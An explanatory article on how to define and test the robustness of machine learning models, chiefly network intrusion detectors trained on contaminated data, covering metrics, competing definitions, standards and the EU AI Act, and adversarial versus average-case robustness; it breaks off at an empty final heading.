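# Robustness of machine learning models to unexpected training and test data: definition and testing

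## What a model, its data and an anomaly detector are

The robustness of a machine learning model is the degree to which it maintains its performance on a task when its training data, or the data it receives later, differ from what its builders expected. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's robustness as "its resistance to exposure to unexpected data for the same task". This short workshop paper is about intrusion detectors, programs that monitor a computer network for attacks. It cites no source for the definition, so the wording is probably the group's own. *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues, 2024) later extended the experiments but omitted the definition.

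UGR'16, a public collection of network traffic from the University of Granada, shows how unexpected traffic can get into a model's training data unnoticed. Its makers recorded the real traffic of a medium-sized internet provider from March to June 2016 for training. In July and August they recorded more traffic while launching their own attacks, and kept it for testing. A detector would learn what harmless traffic looks like from the training data, then be tested on whether it caught the attacks. But Medina-Arco, Magán-Carrión and colleagues (2024), in *Methodology for the Detection of Contaminated Training Datasets*, report that the training data also contained several months of unlabelled botnet activity, the traffic of hijacked machines under remote control. They think this casts doubt on the detection performance that researchers have claimed on the dataset.

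### Models, tasks and three sets of data

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets those numbers using examples. The task determines what the model takes as input and what it should output. In network monitoring, the input is usually a flow, meaning the packets that two machines exchange over one connection, summarized as a row of numbers such as total duration, packet count and the average time between packets. The output is a label that marks the flow as an attack or not.

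Builders normally divide their data into three parts. The training set determines the model's parameters. They use the validation set for choices that training leaves open, such as how sensitive to make the alarm. They keep the test set out of both steps so that they can score the model on data that wasn't used to build it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), for example, started from about 1.43 million distinct harmless flows and drew 80,000 for training, 20,000 for validation and 40,000 for testing. If test data slip into the earlier steps, which is known as data leakage, the score comes out too high. To guard against this, Nkashama and colleagues (2022) set the alarm level on a fifth of their held-out data and computed scores on the other four fifths.

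Using a test score to predict a detector's performance on next month's traffic usually relies on the assumption that every item, in training and in testing, comes independently from the same probability distribution (abbreviated "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). If this holds, the test score is an average over a random sample, and its margin of error is easy to calculate. Suppose a detector raises false alarms on 5% of 40,000 harmless test flows. The standard error is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 40,000, about 0.1 percentage points, so the true rate is almost certainly close to 5%. If the traffic later changes, that margin of error applies only to the old traffic.

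Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that models in use receive all kinds of inputs that the assumption rules out, and can assign misleading confidence to them. Network traffic fits the assumption especially badly. It changes with the season and the software people install, and a single attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, which are not independent. An anomaly detector's training data are also supposed to contain no attacks, while its test data must contain some, so the two distributions differ by design and the assumption can hold at most for the harmless data.

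A dataset's labels can also be wrong. In CICIDS2017, a simulated dataset that remains among the most used in the field, a flow was labelled an attack if it ran between an attacker's address and a victim's address during a given time window. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that nobody had checked what the flows contained. Some "attacks" were empty connections that carried no attack. A fault in the recording software also sometimes swapped a flow's source and destination, so attack flows could be labelled "benign". The three researchers rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traces. Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances*, also found mislabelled attacks in the dataset.

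Few users of such datasets seem to question the categories. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) describes an informal review of intrusion-detection papers and guides in which all but one accepted the dataset's categories as given. The paper also warns that "normal" lumps email, browsing, streaming and downloads into one class. If harmless traffic forms several separate clusters, an attack could fall between them and go undetected.

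### How an anomaly detector works

Salehi and colleagues quote a 1969 definition of anomalies as items that "appear to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". The definition doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much of it counts as marked. An anomaly detector uses a score to measure deviation and a threshold to set how much counts as marked. Its builders train it on data they presume to be normal. It then scores how unusual each new item is and flags the item if the score exceeds the threshold.

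The autoencoder, a common type of neural network, is one example. Its encoder compresses an item x into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder uses that list to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both parts to make the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖² small on normal data, and the same quantity then serves as the anomaly score. For example, if flows have three features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a routine flow (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) might be reconstructed as (0.2, 0.4, 0.1), for a score of 0.01. An attack (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), unlike anything in training, might be reconstructed as (0.4, 0.4, 0.3), for a score of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.59. With a threshold of 0.1, the detector flags only the attack.

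The example also shows why attacks hidden in the training set do damage. If the training data include flows like (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), the network is trained to rebuild them well, so their scores fall and the attack may stay below the threshold. In the 2022 experiments, 1% contamination with bot traffic was enough to make an autoencoder miss the bot attacks altogether.

Other detectors follow the same plan with a different score. Reconstruction methods, the autoencoder among them, score an item by how badly the model rebuilds it. Density methods estimate how probable each region of the data is and treat items in improbable regions as anomalies. Neighbour methods such as the local outlier factor ask how far an item lies from the normal items nearest to it. Boundary methods, for instance the one-class support vector machine, draw a surface around the normal data and flag what falls outside. Isolation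 trees cut the data at random values, over and over, and count the cuts needed to leave an item on its own, which for an unusual item are few. (Nkashama and colleagues file this last method under distance in their 2024 paper, though it computes no distances.)

Each score depends on an assumption about what anomalies look like, and that assumption can fail even with clean training data. Salehi and colleagues collect examples, several from image recognition. An autoencoder that reconstructs normal images perfectly can give a high error when an image shifts by one pixel. Some density models assign higher likelihood to abnormal items than to normal ones. DeepSVDD, a neural boundary method, can map every input to the same point if it is trained too long, so its score no longer distinguishes normal inputs from anomalies.

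Researchers use different terms for detection that assumes normal training data. Salehi and colleagues call it "novelty detection" and reserve "anomaly detection" for work that starts from unfiltered data, which may include a few anomalies. Network researchers mostly use "anomaly detection" for both, and Medina-Arco and colleagues note that unsupervised methods in their field generally assume a clean training set. Laboratory experiments can partly enforce this assumption. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of automatic defences for networks of connected devices, recorded a long stretch of harmless traffic before launching attacks at 1, 10 and 100 packets per second. It left a transition period after each attack so that the effects would not spill over, and it logged when every attack began and ended, whereas an internet provider recording its customers' traffic has no such log.

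Setting the threshold also requires information. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues, 2022) describes two common rules. The first is to set the threshold at a percentile that matches the share of anomalies. If 10% of the test items are anomalies, the threshold goes at the 90th percentile of the scores, so the detector flags the top tenth. The second is to try many thresholds and keep the one with the best result, which the paper recommends for comparing models fairly. Someone installing a detector on a new network may not know the share of anomalies, which the first rule requires, or have labelled examples of them, which the second requires.

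### Measuring a detector

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 flows, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector flags 120 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Normal | 40 (false positives) | 860 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are anomalies (80/120, or 0.67). Recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags (80/100, or 0.80), and the false-negative rate is the share it misses (20/100, or 0.20). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging almost everything or almost nothing, at least when anomalies are rare.

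Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, would be 94% in this example, but a detector that never flags anything would reach 90%. F1 can be similarly misleading. If normal traffic is treated as the positive class, the same table gives a precision of 860/880, a recall of 860/900 and an F1 of 0.97. Alvarez and colleagues found that some published papers treat the normal class as positive and others the anomalies, and they argue for using the rare class, which is normally the anomalies. An F1 of 0.97 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class was treated as positive.

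Changing the threshold changes precision, recall and F1, even though the detector's scores stay the same. Raising it until the detector flags only 60 flows, 55 of them attacks, increases precision to 0.92 but lowers recall to 0.55 and F1 to 0.69.

AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal item, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5. If two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal items score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate (the share of normal items flagged) as the threshold changes.

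AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, which makes it convenient for comparing datasets but misleading for anyone who has to respond to the alarms. If the detector in the table received ten times as much normal traffic of the same kind, it would raise 400 false alarms instead of 40. AUROC would stay the same, but precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.17 and F1 from 0.73 to 0.28. For this reason, Alvarez and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which also needs no threshold but gives more weight to performance on the anomalies.

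All of these figures pool the different types of attack, and Engelen and colleagues criticise the original CICIDS2017 evaluation for not breaking its results down further. If the 20 missed attacks in the table were all of one type, and the test set held no others of that type, the detector would have missed every attack of that type, but the recall of 0.80 would not show this.

### Two older meanings of "robust"

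Statisticians call a procedure robust when its results hold up even though its assumptions are only roughly true. Take five connection times of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, whose mean and median are both 4. If a recording error turns the 6 into 600, the mean jumps to 122.8 and the median stays at 4. A few bad records can also distort a machine learning model. The mean is the value that minimises squared error, and an autoencoder also minimises a squared error, so extreme records can strongly affect both. In machine learning, however, robustness now has a broader meaning. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) lists outliers and gross errors alongside deliberate attacks and changes between training and deployment. *Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* (2024), which credits George Box with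 opening the discussion of model robustness in 1979, also describes today's term as covering several kinds of shift in the data.

Software engineers define robustness by how a running system behaves. Shahrokni and Feldt (2012), in *A Systematic Review of Software Robustness*, use a 1990 standard from the engineering body IEEE, which defines it as the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". They connect it with graceful degradation, where a system under strain still delivers part of its service, and with setting different levels of acceptable behaviour in advance. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* (2025), from a reference work for systems engineers, gives the same definition alongside Scott Jackson's from 2016, which refers to a system's "inherent strength or resistance". The 2022 definition is closer to this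 tradition in its wording, since it uses "resistance" and "unexpected data". Machine learning takes from this tradition the idea that robustness comes in degrees and concerns what a system does when conditions worsen.

The engineering sense of robustness is hard to apply fully to trained models because no document lists the inputs they should treat as unexpected. Ordinary software has a specification that determines which inputs are invalid. Network port numbers end at 65,535, so a flow record that lists port 70,000 is wrong, and a programmer can decide beforehand how to handle it. A trained detector may also receive flows that are valid but look like nothing in its training set, such as a video call over a new protocol. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), on the use of learned models in systems that need safety approval, calls specifying the relevant disturbances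 far from trivial and often impractical or impossible. Anyone testing a model's robustness therefore has to write at least a small part of such a specification first.

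## Stating a robustness claim that can be tested

The 2022 definition omits nearly all of that specification. Two people could apply "resistance to exposure to unexpected data for the same task" to the same detector and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

"Data" could mean the training set or the traffic that arrives later, and a detector can be robust to unexpected data in one but not the other. An autoencoder trained on clean traffic might handle a new brand of router, yet stop catching bots once traffic from a few of them gets into its training set. Nkashama and colleagues tested six deep learning algorithms on contaminated training data, but their wording covers both cases. "Unexpected" also doesn't specify how much of the data is unusual. It could describe a training set of 80,000 flows that contains one attack or one that contains 8,000.

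The word "resistance" leaves open what should hold steady and how much loss is acceptable. The choice of measure matters because one measure can stay the same while another gets worse. If contamination raises every anomaly score by the same amount, for example, the ranking of the flows doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same. But with the old threshold, the detector might now flag half of the harmless traffic. Finally, the phrase "the same task" is clear only if people agree on where one task ends and another begins, and for anomaly detectors they may not.

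### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

The most complete attempt to fill these blanks comes from the philosophy of science. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, point out that "robustness" is missing from the indexes of three influential machine learning textbooks, and that survey papers mostly deal with one narrow kind of it. Their own definition has four parts:

- The target is whatever should stay stable, such as a detector's recall.
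- The modifier is whatever changes, such as the share of attacks in the training set.
- The domain is the range of changes that the claim covers, such as shares of up to 2%.
- The tolerance is the largest acceptable change in the target, such as 0.05.

A target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. A footnote gives the same definition as a formula:

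for every m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain and α the tolerance, while d measures the distance between two values of the target. The expression do(M = m), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets the modifier to m rather than observing it at that value. Suppose a provider's summer recordings contain more bots than its winter recordings. Comparing a detector trained on the summer recordings with one trained on the winter recordings would mix the effect of the bots with the effect of the season. Adding bots to a fixed set of recordings isolates their effect.

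Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.80 after clean training, and 0.79, 0.77 and 0.62 when attacks make up 1%, 2% and 5% of its training set. The distances are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.18. With a tolerance of 0.05, the detector is robust over a domain that stops at 2% but not over one that includes 5%.

In everyday speech, robustness belongs to a single thing, such as a coffee machine that keeps working. Freiesleben and Grote include a modifier as well as a target in their definition because a robustness claim can't be tested unless someone specifies the conditions in which the thing should keep working. They treat the link between the two as causal because testers intervene on the modifier and observe the target. To the objection that a model is just a mathematical function, and functions don't cause anything, they reply that tests run on physical implementations of the function. They add that a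 causal description still works for a pure function, even if it is more complex than necessary.

The domain has to have limits because almost nothing is stable under every possible change. A target is only trivially robust to a modifier that has no causal effect on it, as a detector's recall is to the colour of the server rack. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that every model does badly on some distribution of data. The tolerance allows for some change in the target, since few applications need perfect stability. A model that supports clinical decisions should have a much lower tolerance than one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers. They offer no procedure for choosing the number, so two honest testers can still disagree about it, but stating it makes the disagreement explicit.

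The formula must hold for every m, so a single value of m that breaks the tolerance makes the claim false, however unlikely that value is. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights each scenario by its probability, so that a very improbable disaster barely affects the estimate. Whoever picks the domain therefore has a lot of influence, because including or excluding a single case, even a far-fetched one, can determine whether the claim is true.

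The formula also has two minor problems. Because d is a distance, a detector whose recall rises by 0.10 after some change counts as not robust, whereas a tester would normally count only losses. Neural networks also start training from random parameters, so recall differs slightly between two training runs on identical data. The formula treats T as a random variable but doesn't specify whether to compare averages, worst runs or something else.

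Freiesleben and Grote's account formally covers contaminated training data. They allow any stage of building a model to act as a modifier if it comes before the target, and they list data collection among the examples. But in a footnote they set aside poisoned training data because their concern is with changes after deployment. Their description of robustness testing also assumes a fixed model, whereas a contamination test trains a new model at each contamination rate. Such a test examines the training procedure, so the robustness claim should name that procedure.

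### What makes it the same task

None of the four parts corresponds to the words "for the same task". The closest idea in Freiesleben and Grote's paper is task conceptualisation, the stage at which builders decide what the model should predict, from which measurements, where the labels come from and how to count errors. They say these choices could act as modifiers too, but leave them out because hardly anyone has studied their effect. Keeping these choices fixed is a workable reading of "the same task". If a company decides that cryptocurrency mining on office machines now counts as an attack, a detector that lets it through hasn't shown a lack of robustness, because the company has changed the labels.

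A stricter reading would also keep fixed the probability of each label given the input. Freiesleben and Grote apply this condition to extrapolation, meaning prediction outside the region that the training data cover, but not to robustness. It would be too strict for robustness because it would exclude ordinary changes, such as a rise in the number of attacks a detector faces. Suppose 80% of attacks and 1% of harmless flows use a certain port. Among 1,000 flows with 10 attacks, about 18 use the port, and 8 of those (45%) are attacks. If 100 of the 1,000 flows are attacks instead, about 89 use the port, and 80 of those (90%) are attacks. The probability that a flow on this port is an attack has doubled, even though the attacks look the same and the detector has the same job.

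A contamination test for an anomaly detector needs a fixed list of what counts as an attack, written before anyone alters the data. The detector learns what "normal" means from its training set, so if bots make up 5% of that set, one could argue that bots are now normal traffic and the detector is right to ignore them. Contamination would then change the task and couldn't reveal a lack of robustness. This argument fails only if the task is to flag attacks and the labels come from outside the training set. The list also helps testers decide which unfamiliar but harmless traffic the detector should accept.

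### Rival definitions

A technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), uses a much broader definition. It calls an AI system robust if it can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note in the report, it mostly deals with changes in input data, but the wording is broad so as not to exclude hardware failure and other circumstances. No system meets this definition if it is taken literally, since every system fails when its power is cut, and no finite number of tests could show that a system did meet it.

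Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, adapt Freiesleben and Grote's account for use by engineers. They start with stable performance under variations in the input data, admit that this is too vague to test, and add a domain and a tolerance. Their final definition requires that variations within the domain not degrade performance "below the permitted tolerance level", so improvements no longer count against robustness. This also seems to make the tolerance a minimum level of performance instead of a maximum change, though their discussion doesn't separate the two. The definition covers only input data, although they list data poisoning among the threats to stable performance.

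Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, doubt that a general definition of robustness is very useful. They start from the idea that small changes in input should cause small changes in output, but find that which inputs, which outputs and how small all depend on the use. They reduce the matter to two questions, robustness "of what" and "to what". The first requires a performance measure that suits the purpose. A video filter for children should keep its precision in selecting harmless videos, even if it hides some acceptable ones, while a shoplifting detector might prioritize recall. The second requires a specific list of input changes. They discuss the quality of training data as an influence on robustness, but not as one of the changes a system should withstand.

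The idea that Tamponi and colleagues find too abstract can be stated precisely as a formula. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025) use it in *Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* for models that predict how long fuel cells will last. Their model f is robust if ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε for every input x and every disturbance d no larger than r. The formula compares the model's two outputs with each other, not with the correct answer.

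*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines robustness as consistency between a model's training and testing errors when the environment causes the training and test data to differ.

| Definition | Does it cover changes to training data? | Could a test refute a claim based on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nkashama and colleagues: resistance to unexpected data for the same task | Yes | Not until someone fills in the blanks |
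| Freiesleben and Grote: the target moves by no more than the tolerance anywhere in the domain | Yes in form, but they set it aside | Yes, with one failing case |
| ISO/IEC (2021): the same performance under any circumstances | The wording doesn't exclude it | Yes, for any system, and no test could confirm it |
| Ben Braiek and Khomh: input changes in a stated domain don't push performance below a permitted level | No | Yes, with one failing case |
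| Tamponi and colleagues: a chosen measure stays similar under chosen input changes | No | Yes, once the use case fixes the measure, the changes and the limit |
| Hu and colleagues: small input changes cause small output changes | No | Yes, with one pair of inputs |
| Adhikarla and colleagues: training and test errors stay close | No, it compares two errors of one trained model | Only after someone sets a limit on the gap |

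For contaminated training data, Freiesleben and Grote's form is the most useful of these, despite the footnote, because it is the only one that both allows the training data to change and specifies what would count as a failure.

### Stable but useless

Several of these definitions have a serious flaw, because a detector that never flags anything satisfies them even though it misses every attack. Its output is the same for every flow, so no disturbance can change it, and it satisfies Hu and colleagues' formula even with ε = 0. If error means the share of attacks missed, its training and test errors are both 100%, so the gap between them is zero. Its recall stays at 0 whatever anyone adds to the training set, so it also satisfies Freiesleben and Grote's formula.

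Adhikarla and colleagues accept this result. They call robustness "orthogonal to performance" and say that a model with very poor training and test scores can still count as robust. This usage is consistent, but it would surprise someone who bought a detector described as "robust". Freiesleben and Grote instead consider an analysis of robustness meaningful only for models that perform well enough to begin with. If a model does badly even under training conditions, they write, "robustness is the least of its problems". They state this requirement in their discussion but not in their formula, so someone who copies only the formula will miss it. The simplest fix is to add a second number to the claim, the minimum acceptable performance.

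Requiring perfect stability makes a detector with yes-or-no verdicts useless, as Hornischer (2026) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*. Suppose that the verdict must never change when a realistic input moves by less than some fixed distance r, and that any realistic input can be reached from any other in steps shorter than r, passing only through realistic inputs. If the detector flags one flow, it must also flag every realistic flow less than r away, then every realistic flow less than r from those, and so on until it has flagged them all. The only detectors that meet the requirement therefore flag every realistic flow or none.

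The theorem doesn't apply if a gap wider than r separates realistic attacks from realistic harmless traffic, because the walk between them is then impossible. It also doesn't apply to Hu and colleagues' formula for numerical outputs, because many changes smaller than ε can add up along the way. Hornischer considers letting r vary from input to input, which he finds too weak, and a probabilistic version, which he finds promising. A claim that no individual verdict will ever flip is probably false for any useful detector, so a tester would do better to make the target a rate over many flows, such as recall, and allow it some loss.

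### How robustness differs from generalisation

In the usual sense, a model generalises if it has low error on new data from the same distribution as its training data. An ordinary test set measures this. Robustness concerns what happens when something changes. Freiesleben and Grote treat generalisation as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, as do Ben Braiek and Khomh.

Robustness is harder to distinguish from "out-of-distribution generalisation", which means low error on data from a different distribution. Researchers use both terms for similar tests. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) trained detectors on one of four benchmark datasets and tested them on the other three. It calls the result "generalisability", though another group might have called the same experiment a test of robustness to distribution shift. None of the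 three unsupervised models generalised across every combination of datasets. Two versions of the one-class support vector machine generalised better than the isolation forest, even though they did worse on the dataset they had trained on. A buyer who looked only at the change in performance between datasets would prefer them, and might end up with the weaker detector.

Freiesleben and Grote offer three arguments for keeping robustness separate from out-of-distribution generalisation. One is that the latter has no success conditions, since nobody specifies which distributions count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. This argument is weak because most people who use the word "robustness" don't specify these things either, and anyone could add them to a claim about generalisation.

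They also argue that robustness applies to more than performance after deployment, for instance to the explanations that some tools give for a model's predictions. Contaminated training data support this argument better than their own examples do. A contamination test changes the training data and keeps the test data fixed, so calling it a test of generalisation would confuse it with tests that keep the model fixed and change the test data.

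Their remaining argument is that robustness is causal. When a detector moves from one benchmark dataset to another, the network, the year, the attacks and the recording software may all change at once. The drop in performance is real, but nobody can tell which change caused it or what to fix. A robustness claim specifies a modifier, so a good test varies that modifier and keeps everything else fixed. This seems to be the best reason to keep the concept, although it is really a reason to run better experiments, whatever people call them.

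Another possible objection is that "robustness" is only an umbrella term for unrelated problems. Freiesleben and Grote answer that their four-part form fits all of them. It does, but nearly any stage of building a model can serve as target or modifier, so two claims can share the form and have nothing else in common. A detector that withstands sensor noise may still fail after slight contamination, and adversarial robustness, where an opponent picks the change, needs its own evidence too.

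### What standards, law and auditors ask for

The procedure in the 2021 ISO/IEC report is more useful than its definition. Testers first state robustness goals, including what they will test and which metrics they will use to judge the outcome. They then plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide whether the system has met the goals. If it hasn't, they return to an earlier step, where they may add goals or modify the metrics. This is sensible during development, but it would also let a determined team adjust the metrics until the system passed.

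A later part of the same series closes much of this loophole. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) is a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, dated 8 December 2025. The standards bodies circulated it for comment as a draft international standard, so its text can still change. It keeps the phrase "under any circumstances" but calls this a general goal that involves several distinct properties. To assess a system, an organisation would have to document the domain in which the system should work and the unusual conditions of interest. It would also have to set and justify a limit on the drop in performance before the assessment. If performance drops by less than this limit, the system counts as robust only in that respect.

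The draft separates unusual conditions inside the intended domain from conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, a poor microphone is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers shows users what to expect if they try it with them, without implying that it was designed for them. The draft also requires that the normal and abnormal datasets in a comparison differ mainly in the condition under test. Using a different benchmark as the abnormal dataset would often break this rule.

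The draft offers less for contaminated training data. It suggests retraining a network on random resamples of its data to see how much performance varies, but this changes the training set only mildly. The series also covers only neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues criticise this restriction, which leaves out isolation forests, one-class support vector machines and many other anomaly detectors.

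The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires robustness in systems it classes as high-risk, for example in healthcare, education or law enforcement. As Tamponi and colleagues summarise, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and those that keep learning after release need safeguards against feedback loops that bias their output. The article sets no metrics or thresholds, leaving these to technical standards and to benchmark work by the European Commission and others. A provider therefore can't tell from the law alone whether a fall in recall from 0.80 to 0.75 is acceptable.

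*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates Article 15 into seven checks, including stress testing, monitoring for changes in the data, deliberate fault injection, attacks by a red team and a way to hand control to a person. The checks make the duty easier to act on, but most establish that a test or safeguard exists, and none has a pass mark. A provider could complete all seven without stating how much performance its detector might lose.

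As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind providers of high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed their duties. Parliament approved simplification measures on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act* press notice, 2026). According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the resulting Regulation 2026/1744 delays the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for other high-risk systems to August 2028.

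Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) come closest to a checklist for robustness claims in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. They wanted to establish what a robustness audit should contain. They define a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system, model or component will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions, as judged by stated criteria. A test produces observations, and an audit then judges whether they are enough to support the claim.

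They drew 43 requirements for such audits from 74 studies and added one more after a survey. The requirement on scope is the most relevant here. An audit should state the claim, the system's boundary, the types of disturbance, the possible failures, the operating setting, the assumptions and any justified exclusions. Their explanation lists poisoning among the conditions an audit might cover, and another requirement is that auditors check the data for contamination. Auditors should also repeat the assessment after the model, the data or the setting changes. The requirement added after the survey is that auditors who can't inspect a component or dataset from an outside supplier should explain how this limits their conclusion. This would apply, for example, to a detector trained on a public traffic collection.

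The survey supports the requirements less strongly than its results suggest. The group invited 1,720 people through GitHub and LinkedIn and kept 128 usable responses, and 81% of the ratings were favourable. But the survey measured whether practitioners liked the requirements, and it's easy to agree that an audit should state its scope. The group acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits, so we don't know whether they would have caught, for example, the bots in UGR'16.

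### "This detector is robust", written out in full

Suppose a network operator trains an autoencoder on recorded traffic and worries that some bots have slipped into the recordings. "This detector is robust" could become the following claim, with numbers invented for illustration:

> When bot flows make up 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the 80,000 training flows, the operator's training procedure produces an autoencoder whose recall on bot attacks is at least 0.75 and at most 0.05 lower than after clean training. Its false-positive rate is at most 2%. Both figures are averages over ten training runs, each tested on the same 2,000 bot flows and 40,000 harmless flows, none of which the procedure has used. For each run, the operator sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of 20,000 validation flows that analysts have checked and found harmless. The features and the list of bot attacks stay the same.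 The claim doesn't cover other attacks, flows that an opponent has chosen to fool the detector, or later changes in the network's traffic.

The target is recall, the modifier is the share of bots, the domain is the three percentages and the tolerance is 0.05. The floor of 0.75 excludes a detector that never flags anything, and the limit on false positives excludes one that flags everything. Bot flows replace harmless ones in the training set, so its size stays the same. The three percentages correspond to 400, 800 and 1,600 bot flows.

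The operator should be able to justify each number. The domain might stop at 2% because analysts think they would notice anything larger. A tolerance of 0.05 means accepting up to five more missed bot flows in every hundred. With 2,000 bot flows and a recall of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.009, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a drop of 0.05. This assumes the flows are independent, so the operator should draw them from many separate attacks.

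The claim lists three contamination rates instead of "anything up to 2%" because a finite test can't check every rate in that range. The broader claim requires another assumption, for instance that recall never improves as contamination rises.

Suppose average recall is 0.82 after clean training and 0.81, 0.79 and 0.74 at the three contamination rates, with false positives within the limit. At 2% the drop is 0.08 and recall is below the floor, so the claim is false. The operator could make a narrower claim that stops at 1%, but would have chosen that rate after seeing the results, so should test the new claim on fresh data. The autoencoder in the 2022 experiments, which missed all the bot attacks at 1% contamination, would not meet the narrower claim either.

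## How this differs from adversarial robustness

The operator's claim excludes flows that an opponent has chosen to fool the detector. This exclusion is necessary because the tests behind the claim only measure what happens when nobody picks the data to cause a failure. Adversarial robustness covers cases where an opponent chooses or alters the data to make the model fail. A model can do very well on one kind of robustness and fail completely on the other.

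### Average case and worst case

Let f be the detector, x an input, y its correct label, and L a loss that equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is an error rate. Builders expect data from some distribution P. If the data change for reasons unrelated to the detector, such as noise or a new router, they come from another distribution Q. The error that matters is then the expected loss over Q:

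average case: E_Q[ L(f(x), y) ]

If an opponent is at work, each input x from P comes with a set A(x) of inputs that the opponent could send in its place. The opponent picks the most damaging one each time:

worst case: E_P[ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares training methods for image classifiers, uses the most common version, where A(x) contains every input within a small distance of x.

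Suppose a test set has 1,000 attack flows, and each could arrive in 100 variants with different delays between packets. For 600 of the flows, exactly one variant gets past the detector. The detector misses 0.6% of the attacks on average if the variants are chosen at random, but 60% if the attackers know which variant to use for each flow.

The worst-case error is an upper limit on the error for any way of choosing variants from the allowed set, so if it is low, the error under random delays within that set is also low. It gives no limit for inputs outside the set. The average-case error applies only to the distribution Q, but Q can include large changes, such as a new protocol, that a small set around the old inputs would not contain.

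The average case is also easier to measure than the worst case. A tester can estimate the average by sampling from Q, with the usual margin of error. Finding the exact maximum for a neural network is usually infeasible, so testers run attacks, which search for damaging inputs. If one attack fails, a better one might still succeed. One of Zhang and colleagues' classifiers kept 42% accuracy under one attack and 0% under another. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

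Some claims fall between the two. Freiesleben and Grote's formula requires the tolerance to hold for every change in the domain, but this usually doesn't make it adversarial. If the domain is a list of noise levels, the tester looks for the worst level, but the noise at each level is still random. The tester averages the error over inputs for each change and then takes the maximum, whereas an opponent maximizes the error on each input before averaging. In the example with delays, each variant fools the detector on six flows, so applying even the worst variant to all the traffic gives an error of only 0.6%.

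*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) measured worst-case performance without an adversary. It tested nine models that answer questions about images, using 133 combinations of corruption and severity. On one question set, about 65% to 90% of the 42 mildest settings, depending on the model, typically lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point, but the worst mild setting lowered it by up to 10.8 points. An average over all the settings would hide such a drop, which a single faulty resizing step could cause in practice.

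*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes probabilistic robustness, another intermediate option, which requires a model to withstand most changes to an input instead of all of them. For example, one of Zhang and colleagues' measures is the share of inputs for which the model's answer stays correct under at least 99% of random changes.

### A linear example

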